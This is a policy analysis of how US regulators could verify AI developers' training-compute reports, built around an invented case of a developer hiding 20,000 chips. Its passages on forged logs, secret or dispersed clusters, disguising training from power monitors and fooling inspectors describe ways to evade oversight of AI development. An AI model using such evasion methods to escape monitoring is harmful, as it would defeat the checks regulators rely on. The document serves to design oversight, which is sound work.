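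The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that September. Every quarter, companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned to carry out within six months. They would also have had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with very fast connections between the machines. Commerce could then have sent detailed questions, normally with 30 days to answer.

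The cluster threshold would have given the department a way to look for unreported training runs. A cluster just above the threshold, running constantly at its theoretical maximum, could complete 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, but even at 40% the run would take about a month. If a company reported such a cluster but no training run for a year, officials would have a good reason to ask how it had used the cluster.

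The proposal did not set up inspections, so Commerce would have relied on the companies' answers unless it used section 705 more aggressively. Commerce estimated that at most about 15 companies would have to report. The reporting requirement would have been a much smaller burden than the merger form that a Texas judge later struck down, which applied to every company making a filing.

Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act authorised the executive order. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure physical goods for national defence, such as weapons, energy and medical supplies. She thought the order instead used it to regulate an industry, partly over matters like discrimination and job losses that had little to do with defence. She accepted that section 705 was a plausible source for the reporting duty, but not that it justified the order's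 purposes.

LawAI considered some of the critics' objections weak, including the claim that the Act applies only in a national emergency, but it agreed that continuous reporting in peacetime was unusual. It noted that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected even to using the section for peacetime surveys, which he thought intruded on the owners and employees of American businesses.

Ball and Frazier reached a conclusion similar to Mehra's when they considered whether the government could force developers to submit models for testing. They described section 705 as one of a collection of supporting powers and thought its purpose was to find weak points in supply chains. The two analyses are not fully independent, because Ball and Frazier cite Mehra, and Ball works at the Mercatus Center, which published her paper.

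Their objection is stronger for models than for compute figures. A developer that hands over a model for testing gives the government its product, whereas a report on the number and computing capacity of its chips looks more like the industrial surveys Commerce has carried out for years. Commerce would still need to connect its questions to national defence, which would be easier for a count of the country's large clusters than for a check on one company's advertising.

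No court settled the dispute. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Commerce's power under Section 705 did not depend on Biden's order, because an earlier executive order had already delegated it. A later administration could try again while the Act remains in force, but developers would probably sue.

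## Which tools reach the evidence behind a compute claim

The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have given officials a figure from each large developer and little to check it against. How much the antitrust agencies' tools could help depends on what records a training run leaves and who keeps them.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a developer reports that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer says its chips averaged 40% of that speed. A legal duty applies above 10²⁶ operations. A former employee claims that the developer used 40,000 chips.

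Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula that cloud companies could use to work out each customer's compute:

Compute = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the two accounts give:

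- Developer: 20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations
- Former employee: 40,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Only the second total is above the threshold. The developer wouldn't need to hide all 20,000 extra chips to get below it, because at this speed and duration the run crosses the threshold at about 32,500 chips. It could also report the right number of chips and understate their utilisation or the length of the run. A run on 20,000 chips would cross the threshold too if they averaged just over 65% utilisation or ran for 147 days, so an inspector who counted the chips correctly could still accept a false total.

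A second estimate starts from the model instead of the hardware:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

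Suppose the developer's model has 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and the developer reports training it on about 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula gives 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, within about 3% of the developer's hardware figure. If 40,000 chips had trained the same model at the same efficiency, they would have processed about 4.1 × 10¹³ tokens, about twice as many as the developer reported.

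The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the parameter and token counts also come from the developer. A regulator could confirm the number of parameters from the finished model, but not the number of tokens. The size of the training dataset wouldn't establish the token count either, since developers can train on the same data more than once. Both estimates would also miss the other 20,000 chips if the developer used them throughout the 90 days for a separate stage, such as reinforcement learning.

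Training speed is a better test, and training software normally records it. By the developer's account, the cluster processed about 2.6 million tokens a second, or 130 per chip. A log showing 5.3 million tokens a second would be hard to explain with 20,000 chips, because they would have had to run at about 80% of their peak speed for three months.

### Records that separate the two accounts

Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours and 40,000 provide 86.4 million. If the developer rented the extra 20,000 chips at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental would have cost about $86 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the data centre would have drawn about 20 megawatts if the developer is right and 40 if the former employee is.

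The table lists the records that could show which account is right. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. "Second request" here means any demand that a company must answer before it gets a permission it wants, so it reaches only the company seeking permission. "Subpoena" means a grand jury subpoena. The legal conditions for each tool still apply.

| Record | Who holds it | How someone could alter or lose it | Tools that could obtain it |
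|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | The developer, or a cloud company that runs the cluster | Administrators can edit them, and systems often delete old entries automatically | CID, second request, subpoena, warrant; a 6(b) order could require totals based on them |
| Chip inventories | The developer and the data-centre operator; chip sellers have sales records | The developer can leave chips off its own list but can't change a seller's records | All five for the lists; an FTC CID, a subpoena or a warrant for the chips themselves |
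| Cloud invoices | The developer and the cloud company | The developer can withhold its copy; the cloud company needs its own for billing and tax | All five from the developer; all except a second request from the cloud company |
| Electricity readings | The utility and the data-centre operator | Detailed readings may not last long, and one meter may cover several tenants | All five from a developer that runs its own site; all except a second request from the utility |
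| Training code | The developer | Staff change it constantly, though the version history usually shows the changes | CID, second request, subpoena, warrant; a 6(b) order could ask for a description |
| Checkpoints | The developer, sometimes in rented storage | The files are very large, so developers delete many of them | CID, second request, subpoena, warrant; a 6(b) order is a poor fit |
| Staff messages | The developer, and employees on their phones | Anyone can delete them quickly, and some apps do so automatically | CID, second request, subpoena, warrant; a 6(b) order is a poor fit |

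The scheduler logs come closest to settling the case on their own, because they can show how many chips ran each job and for how long. But the developer controls them unless it rents its chips. Invoices and electricity readings are less detailed, but they come from companies that had no part in the compute claim.

The training code is mainly useful as evidence of utilisation and of what the developer counted. It might show, for example, that the program that totalled the compute left out reinforcement learning. Checkpoints show how the model changed over time. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up a terabyte in each checkpoint of this model, so the developer has an innocent reason not to keep hundreds of them.

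Staff messages are poor evidence of the exact compute total, but they may be the only evidence of intent. If an engineer wrote "leave the second cluster out of the report," the message would give prosecutors evidence, not found in any log, that the omission was deliberate.

### Forged logs and missing runs

A developer that plans to lie can prepare its documents in advance. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a proposal for preventing research fraud, describes how a dishonest researcher could edit a training log after the run, or change the system software so that the chips' activity counters give false readings. A digital signature applied when the run ends would expose later edits to the log, but not a run on machines outside the monitored system, which is what the former employee alleges.

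*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a similar system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The contractor seals its records as it works, and an auditor later repeats selected steps. In tests that included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the system rejected false progress reports, skipped training steps, missing records and wrong checkpoints. According to the paper, these tests do not prove the method secure. The method also requires records sealed during training, so it wouldn't help a regulator who sent a CID for ordinary logs a year later.

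Repeating part of the training can reveal whether a developer did the work it describes. In *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier picks segments of a run at random, runs them again and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. If a share *s* of the run is fabricated and the verifier checks *k* segments, the chance of missing the fraud is at most about (1 − *s*)ᵏ. For ten segments, this limit is 35% when a tenth of the run is fabricated and 0.1% when half of it is. To catch 95% of runs with a tenth fabricated, the verifier needs to check 29 segments.

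The experiments roughly matched the formula, with some bad luck in the sampling. For one network, 22 of 45 runs with a tenth of their segments fabricated passed the check. In 21 of those 22, the ten segments checked at random included no fabricated ones.

This finds work that a developer claims to have done but didn't do. The invented developer instead did more work than it claimed. If its 20,000-chip run was genuine, every segment would pass.

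Re-running becomes more useful when the regulator already knows about all 40,000 chips. The developer might admit to having them but say that half were answering customers' queries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for this situation called compute accounting. The data centre records what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work to check the record. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

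In this case the declared run does not account for 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 27 million of them would be enough to push the total over the threshold. The verifier would therefore need to confirm that at least 16.2 million went to customers, a little over a third of the remainder, which is much easier than checking all of it.

Re-running the segments would take a lot of computing, though. If the developer had saved 1,000 segments of its 90-day run, repeating 29 of them would occupy 20,000 chips for more than two and a half days. The work would also need a facility that the developer trusted with its code and whose results the regulator trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" between rival countries. A US regulator dealing with a US company might find it easier, since a court could order both sides to keep the material confidential.

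None of this works for chips that the regulator doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes undeclared computing at a known data centre from computing at a secret one. A demand for logs might catch the first but would probably miss the second.

### How easily 20,000 chips could disappear

If the extra chips were all in one building, outsiders would have a reasonable chance of finding it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, because these centres need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The hidden half of the invented cluster would draw about 20 megawatts.

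However, that estimate comes from a single analysis, and it assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if the owner conceals them. The developer could also split the chips among 20 sites. Each would draw about one megawatt, and its cooling units would look like those on a hospital or a hotel.

Splitting a run this way makes it slower and harder to manage, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it is becoming more practical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The invented model is 50 times larger, so these runs are a warning about where the technology is going, but they don't show that the developer could do it today.

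The simplest place to hide a training run is probably a data centre that everyone knows about. A large AI company may run hundreds of thousands of chips for its customers, and it could describe 20,000 of them as part of that service while using them to train the model.

### What inspectors could learn on site

An inspector can count chips, compare their serial numbers with purchase records and check that the machines work. She can also see whether a building has enough power and cooling for 20,000 chips or for 40,000. The developer's documents can't provide independent evidence of any of this. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access. In the United States, access would normally require the owner's consent or a warrant.

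Inspectors who count the chips a month after the run learn only how many are there that day, and they have to rely on logs to find out how the developer used them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they also need a record of which chips should be there to compare with what they find.

Inspectors would learn more if they could leave a power meter behind. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated five-minute recordings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second.

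They also tested eight ways to disguise training. Only sharply varying the amount of work between exchanges worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but at least 87% of runs disguised this way were still detected within a day. In small experiments, an operator who trained like this needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. At best, the invented developer's 20,000 hidden chips would achieve about as much as 10,400 chips training openly.

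These results are promising for the version of the case where the developer says its extra chips are serving customers. But the data centre was simulated, and the method detects a regular rhythm, which other software can also produce. The method also has to run during training. None of the tools in the table would let officials install a meter, so they could obtain only readings that someone had already taken. Readings that a utility takes every 15 minutes would not show a one-second rhythm.

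Avellar and Grunewald rate verification methods by how reliably they would detect violations of chip export rules, including violations by well-funded opponents. Ansari instead rates verification methods by whether the technology is ready, using four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative.

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald | Ansari | What it could show in the invented case |
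|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High effectiveness; invasive | Currently deployable | How many chips are on the site that day |
| Checking cloud companies' usage and billing records | Medium; relatively invasive | Currently deployable | How many chip-hours the developer rented |
| Tracing chips from manufacturer to user | Low, if based on export documents; not invasive | Near-term, for a chip registry | How many chips the developer bought |
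| Monitoring a building's power use | Not rated | Currently deployable for rough detection | Whether the site drew 20 or 40 megawatts |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Not rated | Requires research and development | How many operations each chip performed |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Not rated | Requires research and development | Whether the declared run happened as described |

Avellar and Grunewald rated inspections highly for checking whether chips were still where the exporter said they were, which an inspector can do by looking. That rating doesn't cover whether the chips trained a particular model last spring. Their ratings also reflect their own judgment, not tests.

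Ansari's rating means only that inspectors could use existing methods to visit a data centre. He cites Brundage and colleagues, who proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits and think the highest is not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice inspections, tests that destroy samples of the hardware, and constant monitoring to detect deception. So inspectors could count the invented developer's chips now, but they might not be able to tell whether a skilled developer had fooled them.

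### How a company can fool inspectors

An alleged smuggling scheme shows how this might happen. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to send chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working copies that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

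Unlike the smugglers, who had too few chips to show inspectors, the hypothetical developer has too many. It could still use their trick by secretly moving working chips to another site and leaving copies behind, but it would more likely try to keep inspectors away from part of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which officials check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

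Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the company's staff against a list supplied in advance, test whether machines work and look for tampering with labels. Since someone can also forge a serial number, they think a stronger check would be for a switched-on chip to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Remote inspections by video are cheaper but easier to fake, because a company could replace the live video with an AI-generated one.

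### Suppliers' records or a surprise visit

Several researchers trust tracking chips more than searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through the supply chain, which has only a few companies at its narrowest points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using supply-chain records to check whether companies have reported all their computing power, with inspectors examining samples of sales data. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as only a supplement to other methods, partly because someone must first identify a suspicious site.

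In the invented case, suppliers' records work best if the developer rented the extra 20,000 chips. Officials who raided the developer's offices might find the invoices, or they might spend days copying laptops and miss them. With a CID, the regulator would ask the cloud company for one number, the chip-hours it supplied over the 90 days. If the answer was 86.4 million and the developer had accounted for 43.2 million, the regulator would know to investigate the other 43.2 million. The cloud company could also lie to protect its customer, but it would risk prosecution to support another company's compute claim.

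The developer could make this harder by renting 5,000 chips from each of four companies. A regulator that asked only one of those companies would miss most of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information to catch customers who split their work this way. A US agency could also demand the developer's payment records and send a CID to every cloud company that appears in them.

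Cross-checking is weaker when the supplier isn't independent. The FTC's 2024 study covered cloud companies that had invested billions of dollars in the AI developers they supplied. Google trains models in its own data centres on chips it designs, so there may be no outside invoice for the computing time. An investigator would have to rely on the chip manufacturers and the utilities that power the data centres.

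If the developer bought the extra chips openly, the sellers' records would show that it owned 40,000 but not how it used them. A visit after the run would also show the chips but not how they had been used. To find that out, the regulator would need the scheduler logs. If it suspected the logs were forged, it could compare them with electricity readings and question the engineers.

Both approaches work less well if the developer bought the chips through shell companies and hid them. Nvidia's chips often pass through server makers, distributors and many small resellers, and documents can be forged at each stage. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The invented developer's 20,000 hidden chips would be less than half a percent of the 4.5 million left untraced. An agency that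 could compel sellers to hand over their records should be able to trace more chips than researchers working from public information, but it would need to know where the chips were before it could make a surprise visit.

That address might come from an insider. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI publicly credited with contributing to GPT-4, and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. Most of them wouldn't know the exact number of chips, and a company could keep a secret run to a small team. But even that run needs people to install the machines, pay for the electricity and repair failed chips, and any of them might talk.

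A surprise search has the clearest advantage when only the developer holds the important evidence and someone is likely to destroy it, which might be true here of the original logs and staff messages. Even then, investigators could get suppliers' records first. A cloud company's invoice for twice the chip-hours in the developer's sworn report could help prosecutors get a search warrant.

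## What a US compute verification law could borrow

No federal law requires an AI developer to file a sworn report of its training compute. State laws on frontier AI mostly use compute to define which developers they cover, and each developer determines for itself whether it is covered.

### State laws and their thresholds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require developers to report their compute totals. In the invented case, renting the extra 20,000 chips would have cost about $86 million, so a $1 million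 penalty might not deter a developer much.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same compute threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois went further on checking compliance by passing SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a law firm's guide to the new rules. An auditor could check a compute figure if the law required it, but a developer that wrongly believed it wasn't covered would never hire an auditor.

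California may do more. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November 2026, including ongoing oversight of developers.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agree to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants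 Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of its leaders. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

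The task force had already told developers that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but it did not say how it would monitor them or what would happen if they refused, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Clayton later told an interviewer that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reported. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and enforce the rules. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in an interview reported by MeriTalk. His suggestion concerned safety claims in general, but the same arrangement could cover compute.

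In November the task force turned to incentives. At a meeting on the 12th it discussed protecting companies that report AI-related cyberattacks, but news reports disagree about which companies would benefit:

- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, says the aim was to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, come forward without fear of legal consequences.
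- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.
- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Agencies would limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer.

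The first two reports describe relief for victims of attacks, and only the third describes relief for AI developers. None suggests that a developer could use that relief to correct a false compute figure. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting rule by then, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

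### What the FTC could do today

Suppose the invented developer had advertised that it trained its model with 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The FTC could open a deception case, send CIDs to the developer and its cloud company, and sue if the figure was false. The agency is already using CIDs in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. LawAI lists the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier AI, though it thinks a full oversight system would need new legislation.

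To win, the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and to affect their decisions. Most customers care more about a model's price and performance than about its training compute. A European company building the model into its own product might care, because the EU's rules depend partly on that compute.

A company's first FTC deception case usually ends in an order without a fine. The order typically lasts 20 years and requires compliance reports, so the FTC could use one to keep checking a single developer. Each violation of the order carries a penalty of up to $53,088.

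The FTC's deception power is a poor basis for routine checks because it depends on what the developer tells its customers. A developer can avoid it by saying nothing about compute, and many leading developers no longer publish their compute figures. A false figure sent only to a state regulator might not mislead any customer. The FTC would also need to name a suspected deception before sending a CID, so it could not pick developers at random.

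The task force nevertheless plans to rely on existing law. In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*, Kupor points to the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The SEC could investigate a false compute figure in a share offering if the figure mattered to investors. But it would have the same difficulty as the FTC with a developer that said nothing.

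### Six provisions

A compute verification law could adapt six tools that US agencies already use. The wording below is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

| Model | Possible statutory text |
|---|---|
| 6(b) order | Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and every operator of a computing cluster above a set size, shall file a sworn report each quarter and keep the underlying logs for five years. |
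| CID | The agency may demand documents, data, answers or testimony from anyone who may know whether a report is due, true or complete, including cloud companies and chip sellers. |
| Second request | No developer may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until 30 days after certifying its training compute. The agency may extend the wait once by asking for more information. |
| Leniency and whistleblower rewards | A company that corrects a report before anyone questions it owes no penalty for the error. A person whose information leads to a penalty of at least $1 million shall receive 15% to 30% of it. |
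| Criminal enforcement | Anyone who willfully falsifies a required report, leaves a training run out of it, fails to keep the logs or lies to a required auditor faces up to five years in prison. |
| Administrative warrant | A judge may authorise an inspection of a data centre that the agency has selected under a neutral plan. The agency may apply before its first visit and without telling the operator. |

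### Sworn quarterly reports

The reporting threshold in the table is a tenth of that in the California and New York laws. A developer just above the state laws' threshold would therefore have to understate its compute tenfold to avoid filing. The hypothetical developer would have to report its run even based on its own figures.

In each report, the company would list its training runs, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the chips and hours each used. It would also state how many chip-hours it had available that quarter and what it did with the rest. Suppose a company has 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. It reports 43.2 million for the declared training run, 35 million for serving customers and 8.2 million as idle. Even if the company had secretly used all the hours reported as idle for training, at 40% utilisation this would add only about 1.2 × 10²⁵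 operations to the declared run, for a total of 7.4 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. The agency could then concentrate on checking the 35 million chip-hours reported as serving customers.

These reports would reveal honest mistakes and omitted training stages, but not a whole cluster that a developer hid and was willing to lie about under oath.

The cost should be modest, since scheduling software already records most of the data. If 30 companies each spent 200 hours on each of four reports a year, at $150 an hour, they would together pay $3.6 million a year. The law would also need a penalty larger than the $698 a day for ignoring a 6(b) order. A fine of 1% of annual revenue, borrowed from the EU's rules on obstructing inspections, would be $200 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

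Adam Thierer, an analyst who is sceptical of AI regulation, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that disclosure mandates in general can backfire and produce information that isn't very useful. He would prefer a narrower system for critical incidents. His objection is a good reason to keep the form short, but a regulator couldn't tell from incident reports whether a developer had crossed a compute threshold.

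The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Developers could report this on the same form as their chip-hours, but their answers about AI-assisted research would be much harder to check.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Quarterly figures could show a competitor how much a developer spends on reinforcement learning, or when its next model is due. The law could exempt the reports from public records requests and let the agency publish only whether a model is above the threshold. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets already risks dismissal and up to a year in prison.

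### Demands to developers and their suppliers

Unlike an ordinary CID, the version in the table would not have to name a suspected violation. *Morton Salt* suggests that the Constitution allows this.

As in the invented case, the most useful demands would probably go to suppliers. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what cloud companies serving the public can tell the government about their customers. Without a warrant or court order, an agency can generally get only basic account details, such as length of service, session times and means of payment. A cloud company could argue that chip-hour totals go beyond these details. Congress should therefore expressly allow the agency to demand usage and billing totals, but not the customer's code or data.

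The records also have to exist. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules require chip inventory logs only from data centres with a special advance approval, which report to the Commerce Department twice a year. They suggest extending this duty as a way to check exports, and a compute law could apply it to large data centres inside the United States.

Answering a request for a few totals would take a cloud company little work. The strongest objection is that an agency could use such a broad power to punish a developer by sending its suppliers excessive demands. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to choose routine checks at random and to state its reasons in any other demand. The FTC failed to state its reasons in its demand to Media Matters.

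A developer could still delay for months by contesting a demand in court. The law could require it to deposit a sealed copy of its logs with the court within 14 days, while the case continues. The European Commission does something similar when it takes unsearched data to Brussels in a sealed envelope. If the developer won, the court would return the copy unopened. If it lost, the agency would get a copy that nobody could have edited after the deposit.

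### Holding a release until the developer answers

A waiting period would give developers the same reason to cooperate that merging companies have, because they could not release a model until they had answered. A June 2026 order by Trump took a step in this direction by setting up voluntary government checks on frontier models before release, and several bills in Congress would make such evaluations mandatory, according to Tam. As described by Faegre Drinker (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their models down, which is different from a waiting period.

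The government may already have imposed a hold without a law designed for it. Lieu said the Commerce Department had to resort to an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu was arguing for his own bill, so he had reason to present existing law as inadequate.

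Congress could put the hold before training or before release. A hold before training could leave chips idle. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips would cost $960,000 a day, or about $29 million over 30 days. The developer would also have to certify a plan that could change once training began. A hold before release would work better because the developer would by then know how much compute it had used. It could file its certificate as soon as training ended and use the 30 days for safety tests.

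The hold would be effective against developers that answered questions slowly or evasively, but less effective against false answers, as the Amedisys case showed. It also would not stop a developer from using a model internally during the wait, even though the incidents that led to the FTC's 2026 investigation happened during companies' own tests.

Kupor has argued that slowing AI development would not stop other countries from advancing, but a 30-day hold is short compared with the months developers spend on a large model. The law could also make the hold expire automatically unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend it. The free-speech objection is harder to answer. Some courts have treated computer code as protected speech, and judges are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. Courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech. The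 hold would therefore probably face the most serious constitutional challenge of the six provisions.

### Protecting the first to report

Leniency gives each cartel member a reason to confess before the others do, but a false compute report may involve only one company. That developer would instead have to worry that its engineers or its cloud provider might report it. Rewards for employees would probably uncover more false reports than leniency for companies would.

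The reward depends on the size of the penalty. An informant who received 15% to 30% of a $200 million fine would get $30 million to $60 million. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the same share would be $150,000 to $300,000. A senior engineer might earn that in a few months, so it would hardly make up for losing her job. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections for AI workers, as Tam notes, and California's law includes some too, but these protections against retaliation don't compensate someone who can no longer find work in a small industry.

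Amnesty for companies would mainly encourage them to correct honest mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a related idea of giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That paper is about harm done by AI agents, though, and a compute law could offer much narrower immunity. A company that corrected a mistaken report would avoid a fine for it, but would still have to carry out any safety duties it had skipped.

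This narrower amnesty also addresses the main objection, that a developer could understate its compute for years and confess just before being exposed. A company that still had to meet all its overdue duties after confessing would gain less from waiting. But the precautions it skipped might have mattered most when the model was new.

Companies may also hesitate to confess because a corrected compute report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Hoefer (2026) makes this point about candid incident reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Congress could bar private plaintiffs from using the correction itself as evidence, while still letting them obtain the original logs.

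Apart from the share of the fines paid out, the main drawback of rewards would be the staff time spent on mistaken tips. An engineer might send a tip about an unfamiliar cluster in the scheduler without knowing that the company has already reported it. Staff could check most such tips quickly against the quarterly reports.

### Making false reports a crime

Knowingly and willfully lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. If Congress required compute reports, prosecutors with probable cause could therefore seek a warrant to search for evidence of deliberate lies in them, even without a new offence.

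The new offence would add less than it appears to, but it would stop a developer from escaping liability by never keeping the logs, and it would punish staff who lied to a private auditor. The officer who signed the report would also know exactly what he was risking.

Criminal liability is a harsh response to what may be a disagreement about how to count operations. To save memory, many developers discard some intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which can raise the computation from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight. One engineer might report 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a run, while another who included the repeated work might report 1.07 × 10²⁶ for the same run. Both would be honest, but only the second figure would place the model above the threshold. The agency should therefore publish a counting rule before the first reports are due and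 answer developers' questions about it. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a false figure was willful.

Fear of prosecution would still lead companies to have lawyers review figures that engineers could otherwise send directly. It might also make engineers reluctant to sign anything.

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil cases. In December it published guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. The guidance emphasises independent testing and monitoring but creates no new crime, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

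Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that prosecutors should, if asked, notify the task force when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This may prevent two offices from pursuing the same company, but it also gives the department's political leaders an early chance to protect a favoured developer or go after a critic.

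### Short-notice inspections

The wording in the table would let inspectors arrive unannounced, before an operator had time to move chips. The statute should also expressly allow them to attach a power meter to the building's electricity supply, because an ordinary inspection warrant might cover a visit but not a meter left in place for months.

Inspectors could find undeclared chips at a known site, or detect training on chips the operator said were idle, but they would probably miss a secret site.

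Visits would cost the agency more than written demands, though perhaps less than expected. If 100 data centres qualified and a team of four spent a week at each every two years, the visits would take about 1,000 working days a year, or roughly five full-time inspectors, plus preparation, travel and legal work. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site checks labour-intensive and would reserve them for high-risk chip exports. They also suggest that the Commerce Department could accredit private auditors to do some of the work, although no such accreditation system exists yet. Private auditors would save public money, but a developer that chose and paid its own auditor might avoid the strict ones.

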